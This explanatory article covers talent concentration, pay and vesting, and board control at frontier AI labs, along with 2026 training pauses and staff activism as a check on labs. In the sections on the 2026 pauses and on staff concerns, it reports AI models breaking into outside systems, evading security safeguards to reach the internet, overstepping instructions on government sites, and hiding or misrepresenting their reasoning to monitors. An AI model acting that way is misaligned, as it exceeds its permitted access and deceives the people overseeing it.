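# Key-Person Dependence and Employee Leverage in AI Labs

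## How leading AI labs depend on few people

A frontier lab is a company that trains artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the highest level of capability. In late 2026, the leading American frontier labs are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google; Meta, which owns Facebook; and xAI, which Elon Musk founded and his rocket company SpaceX now owns. Together they employ a large share of the most capable AI researchers, a condition called talent concentration.

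Talent concentration can lead to key-person dependence, the degree to which an organisation's results depend on particular people. In the extreme case, a person, a small group or a body such as a board becomes a single point of failure, whose loss or error would disable or redirect everything that depends on it. Talent concentration can also give staff employee leverage, the ability to change an employer's decision because refusing them would harm it more than agreeing. Both can affect very valuable companies. The commentator Parekh (2026), in *AI: Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Frontier Scoreboard*, valued Anthropic at about $1.2 trillion and OpenAI at about $1.25 trillion in November 2026.

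### The work, and the jobs that are hard to fill

An AI model of this kind is a very large set of numbers, called parameters. In pretraining, a lab runs huge amounts of text and other data through thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, and software adjusts the parameters until the model predicts the data well. In post-training, researchers make the model useful to people by training it on examples of good answers and by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, the attempts are scored, and training strengthens whatever led to success. Other teams test the model for abilities and dangers, write the software that spreads the computation over the chips, and run the finished product for customers.

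Many of these jobs resemble jobs elsewhere in the software industry, but leading a large training run does not. The person in charge decides how big the model will be, what mix of data to train it on and how fast its parameters should change, based on much smaller trial runs that do not always predict how the full one will behave. If chips fail or the model stops improving halfway through, the same person has to decide whether to carry on, go back to a saved copy or start again, while the hardware costs money every hour. Designing the training method takes a different sort of judgement, about which tasks to set the model, how to score its attempts and which of many plausible ideas are worth an expensive test.

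People learn this work mostly by doing it, and few employers outside the frontier labs own enough hardware for them to practice on, so higher pay does not quickly produce more candidates. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026), an article on the news site Axios, reports that the best of these researchers are "in extraordinarily short supply".

Anthropic's accounts help explain why a lab will pay so much for them. The company spent $8.945 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026 and $3.152 billion on personnel, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). A researcher whose idea cut the computing bill by one per cent would have saved about $89 million in six months. (Some of that bill presumably pays for serving customers, where a better training method may save nothing.)

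### Headcount and movement between labs

The clearest staff count comes from Anthropic, which had to disclose its staffing when it applied to sell shares to the public. It had roughly 940 employees at the end of 2024 and about 5,300 by September 30, 2026. In November 2024, before that growth, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had gone from about 300 people to 950 in less than a year and had then deliberately slowed hiring. His words were "talent density beats talent mass", as recorded by Contrary Research, an investor's research service.

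The total headcount includes everyone on the payroll, from researchers to lawyers and salespeople, and EconoTimes gives no separate figure for research. The number of people at Anthropic who could lead a training run may therefore have grown fivefold since 2024 or hardly at all. Revenue per employee rose from $1.4 million to $6.6 million in a year, but it does not show how many such people there are, since it depends on how fast customers bought the product.

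Comparison with the other labs is harder still. OpenAI is still private and doesn't have to publish such a count. Alphabet, Google's parent company, employed about 183,000 people at the end of 2024 and Meta about 74,000, but those totals include staff in advertising, data centres and many other areas, and only a small share of them train frontier models. SpaceX's employees mostly build and launch rockets and satellites.

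The labs do not publish the share of their researchers who leave for a rival each year, and the public record consists largely of named cases. Anthropic itself began with such departures. Amodei left OpenAI in December 2020, and 14 other researchers eventually followed him, including his sister Daniela, now Anthropic's president. *Anthropic's 5 Huge Hires From OpenAI, Google, Microsoft And xAI In 2026* (Haranas, 2026) lists co-founders of both OpenAI and xAI, along with Microsoft's president of AI platform, among the company's recruits in the first half of the year. These cases show that even founders move to rivals, but they cannot be used to calculate how often researchers do, because a list of one company's prominent hires omits the people who left it, the people who moved without publicity and the much larger number who stayed where they were.

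### Pay, vesting and tender offers

The shortage became visible in pay during the summer of 2025, when Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, personally recruited researchers from rival labs. Curi reported that the contest pushed pay packages for the most sought-after people into the hundreds of millions of dollars and gave them "enormous leverage over their employers". Unlike a salary, a package of that size typically runs over several years, consists largely of shares and depends on the recruit staying. Only a handful of people receive such offers, so they are weak evidence of what other researchers at the same labs can command.

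*Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000* (Hale, 2026) puts the average monthly cost of each employee above $100,000. The company's accounts support this figure. Personnel costs of $3.152 billion over six months, divided among 5,300 people, come to about $99,000 per person per month, and the true average was higher because the company had fewer than 5,300 people during those months. Most of this cost is not cash. Personnel costs rose by about $2.6 billion from the same period of 2025, with $1.9 billion of the increase coming from payment in shares and $510 million from cash. The average is a poor guide to a typical salary because a few very large grants pull it up, and each new share grant costs more on paper as the company's valuation rises.

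Vesting also discourages employees who are paid in shares from leaving. A company promises an employee a number of shares, or share-like units, which the employee earns in instalments, commonly over four years. Employees who leave keep the shares they have already earned, called vested equity, and lose the rest. Suppose an engineer joins with a promise of 4,000 shares worth $100 each, and half have vested after two years. If the price has risen to $500 by then, resigning means giving up $1 million, compared with $200,000 at the old price. A rival that wants to hire the engineer has to make up that loss. Elite researchers can negotiate better terms, and Curi lists favourable vesting schedules among their perks. Faster vesting leaves them with less to lose by resigning, because they have already earned more of their shares.

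Even vested shares in a private company are hard to sell. Employees usually sell them through a tender offer, an arranged sale in which investors buy shares from employees. Management normally has a lot of influence over when the sale happens and how much each person may sell. Employees waiting for a tender offer have a reason to avoid anything that might lower the price or make the buyers withdraw. OpenAI's staff were waiting for one in November 2023, when the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman.

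A stock market listing can strengthen employees' bargaining position. Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, 2026, and staff with vested shares can eventually sell them to anyone, usually after an initial period when insiders may not sell. This improves their outside option, which is what they would have if their employment ended. A researcher with savings and three rival offers can refuse an instruction that a colleague with a mortgage and unvested shares would accept. A company's outside option is the people it could hire instead, and its bargaining position is weak when very few such people exist.

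### Who can dismiss the chief executive

Anthropic explains in its account of its governance that the board of directors in an ordinary corporation selects and oversees the chief executive. Shareholders elect the board. To know who could remove the head of a lab, one therefore has to know who chooses its directors.

Most of the evidence in this section comes from company documents. *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes the terms of a memorandum that OpenAI signed with California's attorney general in October 2025. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which a company files before selling shares to the American public, sets out the company's voting rules. In April 2026, the Reuters journalists Wang and Binnie quoted the relevant clause of SpaceX's equivalent filing. Alphabet and Meta list their largest voters in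 the proxy statements they send shareholders each year, and their percentages below date from 2025.

| Company | Who can dismiss the chief executive | Who controls that decision |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The board of the commercial company | The non-profit OpenAI Foundation, which appoints and removes every director |
| Anthropic | The board, which has seven seats | The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four directors; the seven co-founders, with 50.1% of general votes, can decide the other three |
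| Google | The board of Alphabet, its parent | Co-founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who together hold just over half the votes |
| Meta | The board of Meta | Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, who holds about 61% of the votes |
| xAI | Holders of SpaceX's Class B shares, for the chief executive of SpaceX | Elon Musk, the chief executive, who controls the Class B vote |

Meta's directors could vote Zuckerberg out, though he could then use his shares to replace them. SpaceX's directors cannot remove Musk at all. He "can only be removed from our board or these positions" by a vote of the Class B shares, which carry ten votes each and which he controls. Investors who objected pointed out that he would have to vote against himself, Fortune (2026) reported. xAI came under these rules because SpaceX bought it in February 2026 (The Next Web, 2026). Musk held 85.1% of SpaceX's votes before the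 listing, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026), and more than 82% afterwards, according to AFP's *All in on Musk, SpaceX's self-declared 'dream weaver'* (2026).

OpenAI's Foundation owns only 26% of the commercial company but has power over all its directors. Many of the Foundation's directors also sit on the commercial board, so they are largely supervising themselves. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of non-profit tax law whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, thought it "hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits" in that position. Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano are partial exceptions. Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, sits only on the Foundation's board, and Christiano, who joined that board in September 2026, attends the commercial board without a vote. The safety committee can also halt the release of a model, but that power is separate from the power to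 dismiss anyone.

Anthropic's arrangement is the most elaborate. The Long-Term Benefit Trust has seats for five trustees with no financial interest in the company, and its single special share lets it elect and remove a majority of the board. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, from the newsletter Popular AI (2026), notes that the trustees do not manage the company or set its strategy. They influence it through the directors they choose. That influence can be weaker in practice than the trust's formal powers suggest. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), one of the trust's four board seats was empty in early October 2026, which left three directors chosen by the trust and three others, and the chief executive broke ties under the company's charter at the time.

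The votes of Anthropic's founders belong to a company that all seven of them own, so no single founder has Musk's position. If most of them cannot agree, their special share votes in the same proportions as the public's shares. Anthropic's rules also in effect provide for the founders' departure. The special share disappears if the number of founders in the arrangement stays below three for 90 days, according to Lichtenberg's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026). Directors would then serve staggered three-year terms, which slow any outsider's attempt to take over the board, according to the Reuters report in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026).

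Anthropic's employees also have a formal role in its governance. They receive a class of shares with no financial value and a vote on certain limited matters. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the rules to mean that founders and employees acting together can overrule the trust. If he is right, Anthropic's staff share a formal power to overrule the trust, while staff at other labs must rely on persuasion and the threat of resignation.

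### Exit and voice

The standard terms for that choice come from the economist Albert Hirschman. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), he asked what people do when an organisation they belong to or buy from gets worse. They can leave (exit), or they can object from inside and try to change it (voice). People usually rely on exit in markets and voice in politics, and Hirschman focused on how each affects the other.

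Employees who object to a lab's conduct can resign or press for change from inside, which Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* calls exit and voice. Exit can weaken voice. Hirschman noticed that Nigeria's railways stayed bad despite competition from lorries, and he suspected that the competition was part of the reason, because the customers who would have complained most had already switched. Similarly, if the researchers most worried about a lab's conduct resign first, those who remain will put up less resistance. But the possibility of exit also strengthens voice, since managers listen more to someone who could plausibly leave. Loyalty, in Hirschman's sense, is an attachment that delays exit and so gives voice time to work.

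Researchers at frontier labs have unusually good alternatives, so they can leave easily and their objections are hard to ignore. But the obvious alternative is another frontier lab. When someone leaves over safety and joins a competitor, they hurt one lab and help another, so whether the field becomes any safer depends on how much the two labs differ. Jacob Coxon moved between competitors, though not necessarily over safety, when he worked on training research at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. In September 2026 he resigned from Anthropic too, accusing AI companies of "gambling with our lives" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*). Several colleagues who stayed at Anthropic publicly endorsed his concerns. His exit prompted them to speak up, which is close to the reverse of the railway case.

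Contracts and laws affect how much people risk by speaking out. A non-disparagement agreement is a contract term that forbids a person to criticise a company, and it can still apply after the person leaves. Whistleblower protection reduces the risk by making it illegal to punish people who report wrongdoing or danger through specified channels.

### A leader, a technical group and a workforce

Discussions of "dependence on people" at AI labs often conflate situations that require different evidence. Dependence on one leader means that the organisation would lose its direction, its investors' confidence or its staff's allegiance if that person left. SpaceX is the clearest example. It concedes in its filing that losing Musk could threaten the company's existence, and it names no successor, according to the trade publication BeInCrypto's *$1.75 Trillion SpaceX IPO Hardwires Elon Musk As Single-Point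 Founder Risk* (2026). The warning deserves some discount because lawyers draft such warnings to be gloomy, and this one concerns rockets as much as AI. Control also doesn't imply dependence. Musk's voting power prevents anyone from dismissing him, but it doesn't show whether the engineers at xAI could train a good model without him.

A lab depends on a small technical group because of what its members know. It could keep its chief executive and 99% of its staff and still lose months if the people who know how to run its largest training jobs left together. The nine-figure pay packages are evidence of this kind of dependence, or at least that employers believe in it. Each member of such a group can bargain alone, because rivals will bid for one person. An employer can reduce the risk by having several people learn each critical job and write down what they know. It may also turn to automated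 AI research, which uses AI systems to design, test and train new ones. Mowshowitz believes this is Anthropic's core business plan.

A lab depends on its workforce as a whole even if it can replace any single employee. Anthropic added more than 4,000 people in 21 months, so it could evidently absorb steady resignations, but it could not replace most of its staff in a week. Employees have this leverage only when many of them act at once, which is difficult to arrange because each risks losing unvested shares and none can be sure the others will follow. A threat by most of a company's staff to leave with a dismissed leader is therefore strong evidence that the company needs its workforce, but much weaker evidence that the leader's own skills are irreplaceable. Staff may follow a leader out of loyalty, to protect their shares, or because they expect everyone else to go.

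## Whether a few people's decisions steer the whole field

Mark Zuckerberg can decide what Meta trains, but his decision affects the rest of the field only if other labs react to it or need something that only Meta provides. One view is that the field is fragile because a few leaders and directors make choices that everyone else has to accept. The opposing view is that it is resilient because several companies can do the same work and will continue if one of them struggles or stops.

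### The case that the field is fragile

Dario Amodei has built Anthropic's strategy, which he calls a "Race to the Top", around the influence one lab can have on the others. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that AI's builders and the societies that govern it largely determine how dangerous it will be, and he rejects the idea that building AI is a gamble with fixed odds. When recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done this, he writes, the other companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice. He thinks the leading company influences the others most, but concedes that being ahead also accelerates the field.

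Amodei offers this as a reason for hope, but rivals can also copy reckless decisions. Mowshowitz (2026) replies in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's own race towards superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) induces other companies to race too. He also slightly doubts the reasons recruits give, because a candidate who wants to look like a good cultural fit may praise a practice that had little to do with the choice, which leads the rejected company to overrate that practice. More broadly, Sam Altman has warned against leaving power over AI with a few entities, according to Kanchwala in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*.

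The argument for fragility can be set out in four steps:

1. A handful of companies work at the frontier, and in each of them a few people decide what to train and when to release it.
2. These companies compete for the same customers, investors and recruits, so a bold move by one puts pressure on the others to match it.
3. Hardly anyone can overrule those few people in time.
4. Therefore one company's leader or board can change what the whole field does.

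The voting rules at Meta and SpaceX support the claim that few people can overrule a leader. A government could, but the US government has shown little interest in doing so. In September 2026, President Trump told reporters that the country would not be "putting on brakes" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*).

### The case that the field is resilient

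The best-known statement of the opposite view is *We Have No Moat, and Neither Does OpenAI*, a leaked 2023 memo by the Google engineer Luke Sernau. Sernau argued that volunteers and small companies were using models anyone could download to solve problems the big labs still struggled with, in weeks and for far less money. He didn't think secrecy would help, because Google's researchers regularly left for other companies and "we should assume they know everything we know".

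Today's lab leaders accept parts of this argument. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, write that competition "helps prevent a concentration of power". Amodei writes that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

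The field's resilience to a few people's decisions is not always good. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, Lifland (2026) says he believes that making the risk from AI very small would take many years of slower development. The American lead over China is much shorter than that. He concludes that even a slowdown across the whole United States would probably not be enough without an international agreement.

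The argument for resilience also has four steps:

1. The knowledge needed to build a frontier model reaches rivals within months, through published research, departing staff and the study of released products.
2. Several companies have the money and chips to use that knowledge.
3. Those companies want to press ahead whatever the leader does.
4. Therefore a decision at one company may change who is in front, but it has little lasting effect on where the field goes or how fast it gets there.

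Someone can accept most of both lists, and Amodei more or less does. The main disagreement is about motive. People who think the field is fragile believe that what rivals want depends a good deal on what the leader has just done. People who think it is resilient believe that rivals feel pressure to match a bold move but not to match restraint, because a company that slows down leaves customers for the others to take. Evidence about how fast rivals can catch up settles only part of the dispute, because a company may be able to build something and still choose not to.

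Amodei believes strongly in the force of example, but he thought he could take only one of the three steps in his own plan alone. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), the first of his two essays, sets out the plan. In the first step, Anthropic committed by itself to giving outside evaluators access to the company much like an employee's. The second step, common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, would require other companies to take part, and probably governments too, since some forms of coordination between competitors are legally difficult. The third step was coordination with authoritarian countries.

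### A shock to one company and a change in the field

A severe crisis at one company can leave the field's direction and speed much as they were. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, for example, the dismissal did not prevent Google or Anthropic from training their models. A change of direction would mean that several labs started building different things or released them under different rules, and a change of speed would mean that the first lab to reach a given level of ability did so earlier or later than it otherwise would have.

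Companies' disclosures to investors about key people concern the first kind of event, a shock to one company. SpaceX warned that losing Musk could threaten its existence. In its annual report for 2023, Meta told investors that it depended on Zuckerberg and that he takes part in combat sports, extreme sports and recreational aviation, which carry a risk of serious injury or death. Anthropic's share rules provide for the departure of its founders, but they don't show how much its research would suffer if they left. OpenAI, as a private company, has published no offering document.

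Google's history is a reason to discount companies' warnings that they depend on a few people. Before going public in 2004, Google told investors that its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, and its chief executive, Eric Schmidt, were critical to its management. Schmidt stepped down as chief executive in 2011, and Page and Brin left their executive posts in 2019, but the company kept growing. Such warnings are better evidence of who matters to a company now than of what would happen if those people left.

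Some simple arithmetic shows how a decision at one company can affect the speed of the field. Suppose the leading lab would reach some level of ability in June and its closest rival in September, a lead of three months. If the leader pauses for six weeks, the first lab to reach that level does so in mid-July, so the field is six weeks late. If the leader pauses for a year, the rival gets there first in September, and the field is only three months late. If P is the length of the pause and L is the lead, and the rival keeps to its own schedule, then

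delay to the field = min(P, L),

which means whichever of the two is shorter.

The leading lab therefore still has influence when rivals catch up quickly, since a short pause can delay the field by the pause's full length. But quick catch-up limits how much delay one lab can cause alone, and a pause by the second-place lab causes none by this measure. The delay can exceed this limit if the leader's rival also slows down, and it shrinks if the rival speeds up to take advantage of the pause. The effect of a company's decision on its rivals' plans can matter more than the direct loss of its own work.

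### The release of ChatGPT in November 2022

OpenAI spent most of 2022 preparing a more powerful model, GPT-4. In mid-November, its executives told staff to release a chatbot built on an older model within about two weeks. Some of them feared that a rival would release one first, Kevin Roose reported in *How ChatGPT Kicked Off an A.I. Arms Race*, a New York Times article of February 2023. The executives also wanted feedback to help improve GPT-4. ChatGPT appeared on November 30. Helen Toner, who was on OpenAI's board at the time of the release, said in 2024 that the board had not known in advance and learned of it on Twitter. The decision had wider effects than almost any other at a frontier lab, and the board, which supervised the chief executive, apparently had no part in it.

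Google already had the technology. Its researchers had published the transformer, the design ChatGPT relies on, in 2017, and the company had shown its own conversational model, LaMDA, in May 2021 but kept it from most of the public. In December 2022, CNBC reported that Google's leaders had explained this caution to staff by citing the reputational risk of a chatbot that gave false answers. Later that month, the New York Times reported that Google's management had declared a "code red" over the threat to its search business.

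Google already knew how to build a chatbot when ChatGPT appeared, and over the next few months it changed its mind about offering one. It announced Bard on February 6, 2023, and opened it to users in the United States and Britain on March 21, less than four months after ChatGPT's release. In April it merged its two main AI research groups, Google Brain and DeepMind.

Anthropic also changed course. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), the company explained that it had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and chosen to use it for safety research rather than release it. It began to deploy Claude once the gap between the model and the public state of the art had narrowed. ChatGPT did much to narrow that gap. Two companies that had held back chatbots they could have released both released them within four months of OpenAI's decision.

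This is good evidence that one lab's move can change what its rivals want to do, but OpenAI's executives hurried because they expected somebody else to go first. If they were right, their decision brought the race forward by months rather than starting it. The public's response also mattered as much as the decision. Two weeks before ChatGPT came out, Meta released a public demo of Galactica, a model that wrote scientific text, and withdrew it after three days of criticism, and no rush followed. Google reacted to a product that millions of people had started using, which OpenAI's leaders could not have arranged by themselves.

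### OpenAI's restraint in 2026

Restraint is a harder test of a leader's influence than a release, because a rival loses money by copying restraint. OpenAI had started to slow down before the autumn. In July 2026, during an internal test, several of its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, says that the company responded by pausing reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and that its largest planned run of that training remained on hold. New monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covered. OpenAI's *pacing our model development* says that other research, training and customer products continued.

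OpenAI paused training of its most powerful models in September after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet, according to Lotz's *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (2026). Condon reported that the decision came hours after OpenAI disclosed on September 25 that its AI agents had overstepped their instructions on federal government websites. OpenAI said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and that it expected to "hit pause" again. On October 23 it disclosed that it had resumed training with tighter security and no internet access, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

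During the pause, OpenAI also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reported that the company's own researchers had raised the security concerns. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent at finishing tasks, but the company had to weigh this against its unauthorised behaviour. OpenAI shelved it and released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

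The pause lasted at most four weeks, since OpenAI had resumed training by October 23. By the arithmetic above, it could have delayed the field by at most four weeks unless other companies changed their plans. Shelving the model probably hurt OpenAI more, since its customers waited several weeks longer for an improvement, but those customers could buy from a competitor in the meantime.

### Whether any rival followed

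Anthropic is the rival with a documented slowdown, and the timing makes it unlikely that it was simply imitating OpenAI that summer. When OpenAI announced its first pause on August 18, Anthropic's position was that its safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require one, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Two weeks later, Anthropic revealed that it had also paused some training. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reported that the pause had lasted several weeks and followed two incidents with Anthropic's own models, disclosed in late July. Since only about two weeks separated the announcements, Anthropic's pause had probably begun before OpenAI announced its own. Both labs had similar accidents and reacted in similar ways. Some people in the industry credited the pauses to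 an open letter from staff at several labs.

At a staff meeting in September, Altman raised the possibility of coordinating a voluntary pause with rival labs, though agreement looked difficult, according to Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. OpenAI stopped alone later that month.

On November 30, Amodei revealed that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to improve the security of the model's parameters and the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its makers intend. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company moved more than 100 technical employees from reinforcement learning, pretraining and running models to work that included alignment. Anthropic also adopted a trial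 rule that, after training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model in research to make later models more capable.

Anthropic did slow down after OpenAI's September pause, but nothing shows that the pause was the reason. According to Lotz, Amodei called the delay proactive and denied that any safety or security incident had prompted it. There is better evidence that OpenAI's Hugging Face incident influenced Anthropic's thinking. In his September essay, Amodei wrote that the incident and AI's growing role in building the next generation of AI had convinced him the field must slow down, and he urged every frontier company to act as if the incident had happened to them.

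Influence may also have run the other way, from Anthropic to OpenAI, on access for outside evaluators. Anthropic promised in September to give them access much like an employee's. Altman later promised "employee level" access too, but the pilot programme OpenAI announced in November appeared much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). That fits Amodei's account of a race to the top, though it suggests a rival can adopt a practice in name faster than in substance. The White House had also encouraged similar steps across the industry, so Anthropic's example was not the only pressure on OpenAI.

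Fear of losing business may keep rivals from copying restraint, and both companies have acknowledged that slowing down puts them at a competitive disadvantage. Investors do not seem to have punished Anthropic for its restraint. Parekh noted that its shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of Amodei's second essay. One morning in a nervous market is weak evidence, though, and shareholders may have judged that six weeks was too short to lose many customers.

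### How quickly others catch up

Amodei estimated the gaps between labs to show how much a six-week delay hurts Anthropic, as the passage StanislavKrym quotes makes clear. He therefore had a reason to describe the race as close, though as head of a competing company he is also well placed to judge.

By his figures, if the leading American lab stopped and the others kept to their schedules, a rival would usually catch up within a few months. If every American lab stopped, Chinese companies would usually catch up within 6 to 12 months. If he is right, these short gaps support the resilient view's claim that knowledge spreads quickly, and they fit Lifland's doubt that a purely American slowdown could last long enough.

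But the estimate may overstate the followers' ability to advance on their own, because it describes the gap while the leaders are still moving. Catching up is easier than advancing the field because a follower can study a rival's product, train on its answers and skip approaches that have already failed elsewhere. It would lose some of that help if the leaders stopped.

Catching up quickly also depends on a small number of decisions. The volunteers Sernau admired in 2023 were mostly building on LLaMA, a model that Meta had shared with researchers and that then leaked online. If companies stopped sharing new models, people could keep using the ones they had already downloaded, but they would start to fall behind.

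### What would separate the two views

On the fourth anniversary of ChatGPT's release, Altman called for limits on how far superintelligence may surpass people. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, responded sarcastically: "If only there was someone who could do something about it." The joke depends on Altman being able to change the field's course by himself, which the resilient view denies.

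The events of 2026 cannot settle whether a few people steer the field, because the labs that slowed down had suffered similar accidents and faced the same public pressure. A better test would be a long pause by the leading lab, for a reason its rivals do not share and with no law forcing them to match it. If the rivals postponed their own training runs, and the field reached some agreed level of ability later than the loss of the leader's head start could explain, that would suggest a few people do steer it. If a rival reached that level on its original schedule and took the leader's customers, that would suggest the field is resilient to such decisions.

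Anthropic's delay until January is a small version of this test, because Amodei does not attribute it to any incident. The six-week delay is shorter than the usual gap between labs, so the date of the next record-breaking model will reveal little. It would be more useful to know whether OpenAI or Google moves the start of its next pretraining run. Labs rarely publish those dates, so outsiders may have to learn them from evaluators with access to the training schedules.

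## Whether staff power is a useful check on AI labs

Researchers at a frontier lab write its training schedule and see test results and accidents that outside evaluators may learn about months later, or never. This is one reason some people hope that staff can restrain a lab when its board, its competitors and the government fail to. To do so, staff would need enough leverage to change a decision, and they would have to use it for the benefit of people outside the company.

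### The case for staff as a check

Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, cited more than two dozen sources familiar with internal debates, who said many employees no longer believed the most powerful unreleased models could be released safely. Some of these models had hidden their reasoning or produced a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. The public had little chance of noticing because it had never used the models, and a regulator who examined only released products would miss the problem too. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Her sources were anonymous, so the article is better evidence of what staff fear than of how dangerous the models are.

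People who work on a system every day tend to understand how it fails. Nedzhvetskaya and Tan (2024), in *The Role of Workers in AI Ethics and Governance*, call this proximate knowledge. In their example, a group that included 14 AT&T employees wrote to President Reagan in 1986 about his planned Star Wars missile defence. The group argued that its software would contain too many errors for anyone to run it responsibly. Workers also claim a say because a system harms them directly, as when a delivery app sends its drivers against traffic, or because they made the product and feel responsible for its use.

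Nedzhvetskaya and Tan collected news reports of more than 300 collective actions by tech workers between 2010 and 2020. Twenty-five concerned AI, and ten of those opposed a particular corporate contract. Employees' close knowledge of the technology helps less in contract disputes. For example, a researcher who has tested a model is well placed to judge whether it is safe to release, but has no special insight into whether an army should use it.

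Some staff are also hard to replace. In 2019 Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of DeepMind, advised AI researchers to "vote with their feet" if they disliked what a company was doing. Because AI researchers were scarce, he said, "researchers individually have a lot of power". *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) opens with this remark and tries to explain where the power comes from. It borrows a definition from labour economics, in which bargaining power is the "ability to impose costs on the other side for failing to agree", combined with the ability to avoid or bear one's own costs.

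Belfield checked five conditions that tend to give workers power over their employers and thought the AI community met four of them. Tech companies' products need constant upkeep, so managers cannot rely on stockpiled goods during a dispute. The work requires rare skills, demand for those skills exceeded supply, and researchers were fairly willing to act together. The fifth condition, the structure of bargaining, favoured employers because few staff belonged to unions and many had signed non-disclosure agreements.

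He could not tell in 2020 whether a growing supply of graduates would catch up with demand. Judging by the pay packages of 2025, it did not at the top of the field. An article for Brookings, a think tank in Washington, cites one AI technologist's earlier guess that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to make a state-of-the-art model, but notes that the number has since grown.

Finally, staff can act faster than regulators. In April 2018, 50 researchers announced a boycott of KAIST, a South Korean university, over a suspected autonomous weapons project with an arms company. According to Belfield, the university soon made clear that it would not work on such weapons. About two months after an employee letter, Google announced that it would not renew Project Maven, its contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon. Governments agreed in late 2013 to start discussing autonomous weapons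 under an arms control convention, but they still had not agreed on a ban when Belfield wrote. The comparison is somewhat unfair to governments, because one university can make a promise far more easily than dozens of countries can sign a treaty.

*AI Worker Power Is Near Its Peak*, a May 2026 essay in the newsletter Obsolete addressed to lab staff, argues that without legislation their labour is one of the main forces shaping what the industry does, and that they will lose this power if they succeed in automating their own jobs. That week, DeepMind's British employees had voted to unionise, a first for a frontier AI company. A DeepMind researcher made a more modest version of the argument to Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*: "We need to use the little leverage that exists".

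### The objection that staff are weak

Managers usually decide what to do about a danger that staff report. In Nedzhvetskaya and Tan's account, a worker or an in-house ethics specialist identifies a harm, management chooses how to treat it, and staff who disagree can then protest. By then management has several advantages, since it can wait for people to lose interest, hire others to do the work, or dismiss the organisers as a warning to other staff. Employing ethics specialists need not weaken management's position, because the company still controls how it uses their advice.

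Tech companies have repeatedly dismissed employees who criticised them. Google removed Timnit Gebru, a co-leader of its AI ethics team, in 2020 after she submitted a paper that criticised a type of model central to its search business, though Google described her departure as a resignation. Amazon fired Emily Cunningham and Maren Costa the same year after they publicly criticised its handling of Covid-19 and its environmental record. In October 2026, OpenAI fired three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information, which Curi read as a signal that the company would tolerate only limited dissent.

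Employers can also make it harder for staff to organise. A former Google employee who resigned over Project Maven told Nolan that the company afterwards shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network. She thought layoffs had weakened staff too. *The Future of Tech Labor* (Sum, Konvicka and colleagues, 2025), based on interviews with 44 people who organise tech workers in the United States, also describes legal obstacles. Staff on H-1B visas depend on their employer for their immigration status, so they risk more by speaking out. An American union normally has to win a majority vote at each company, and a minority union, such as the one at Google's parent company, cannot negotiate a collective contract. Three of the four researchers had been heavily involved in union campaigns, which may have shaped how they saw these problems.

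A more serious problem is that the people most worried about a lab's conduct may be the ones it can most easily do without. The largest training jobs may stop if the people who run them resign, but the next model may come out sooner if safety researchers do. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, said in August 2024 that nearly half of the staff who had once focused on long-term risks had left (Fortune, 2025), yet OpenAI kept releasing models. Jan Leike, who had helped lead its work on controlling very capable AI, wrote that he had disagreed with the company's leaders for "quite some time" before he quit. When he resigned, he also lost whatever influence he still had as an employee.

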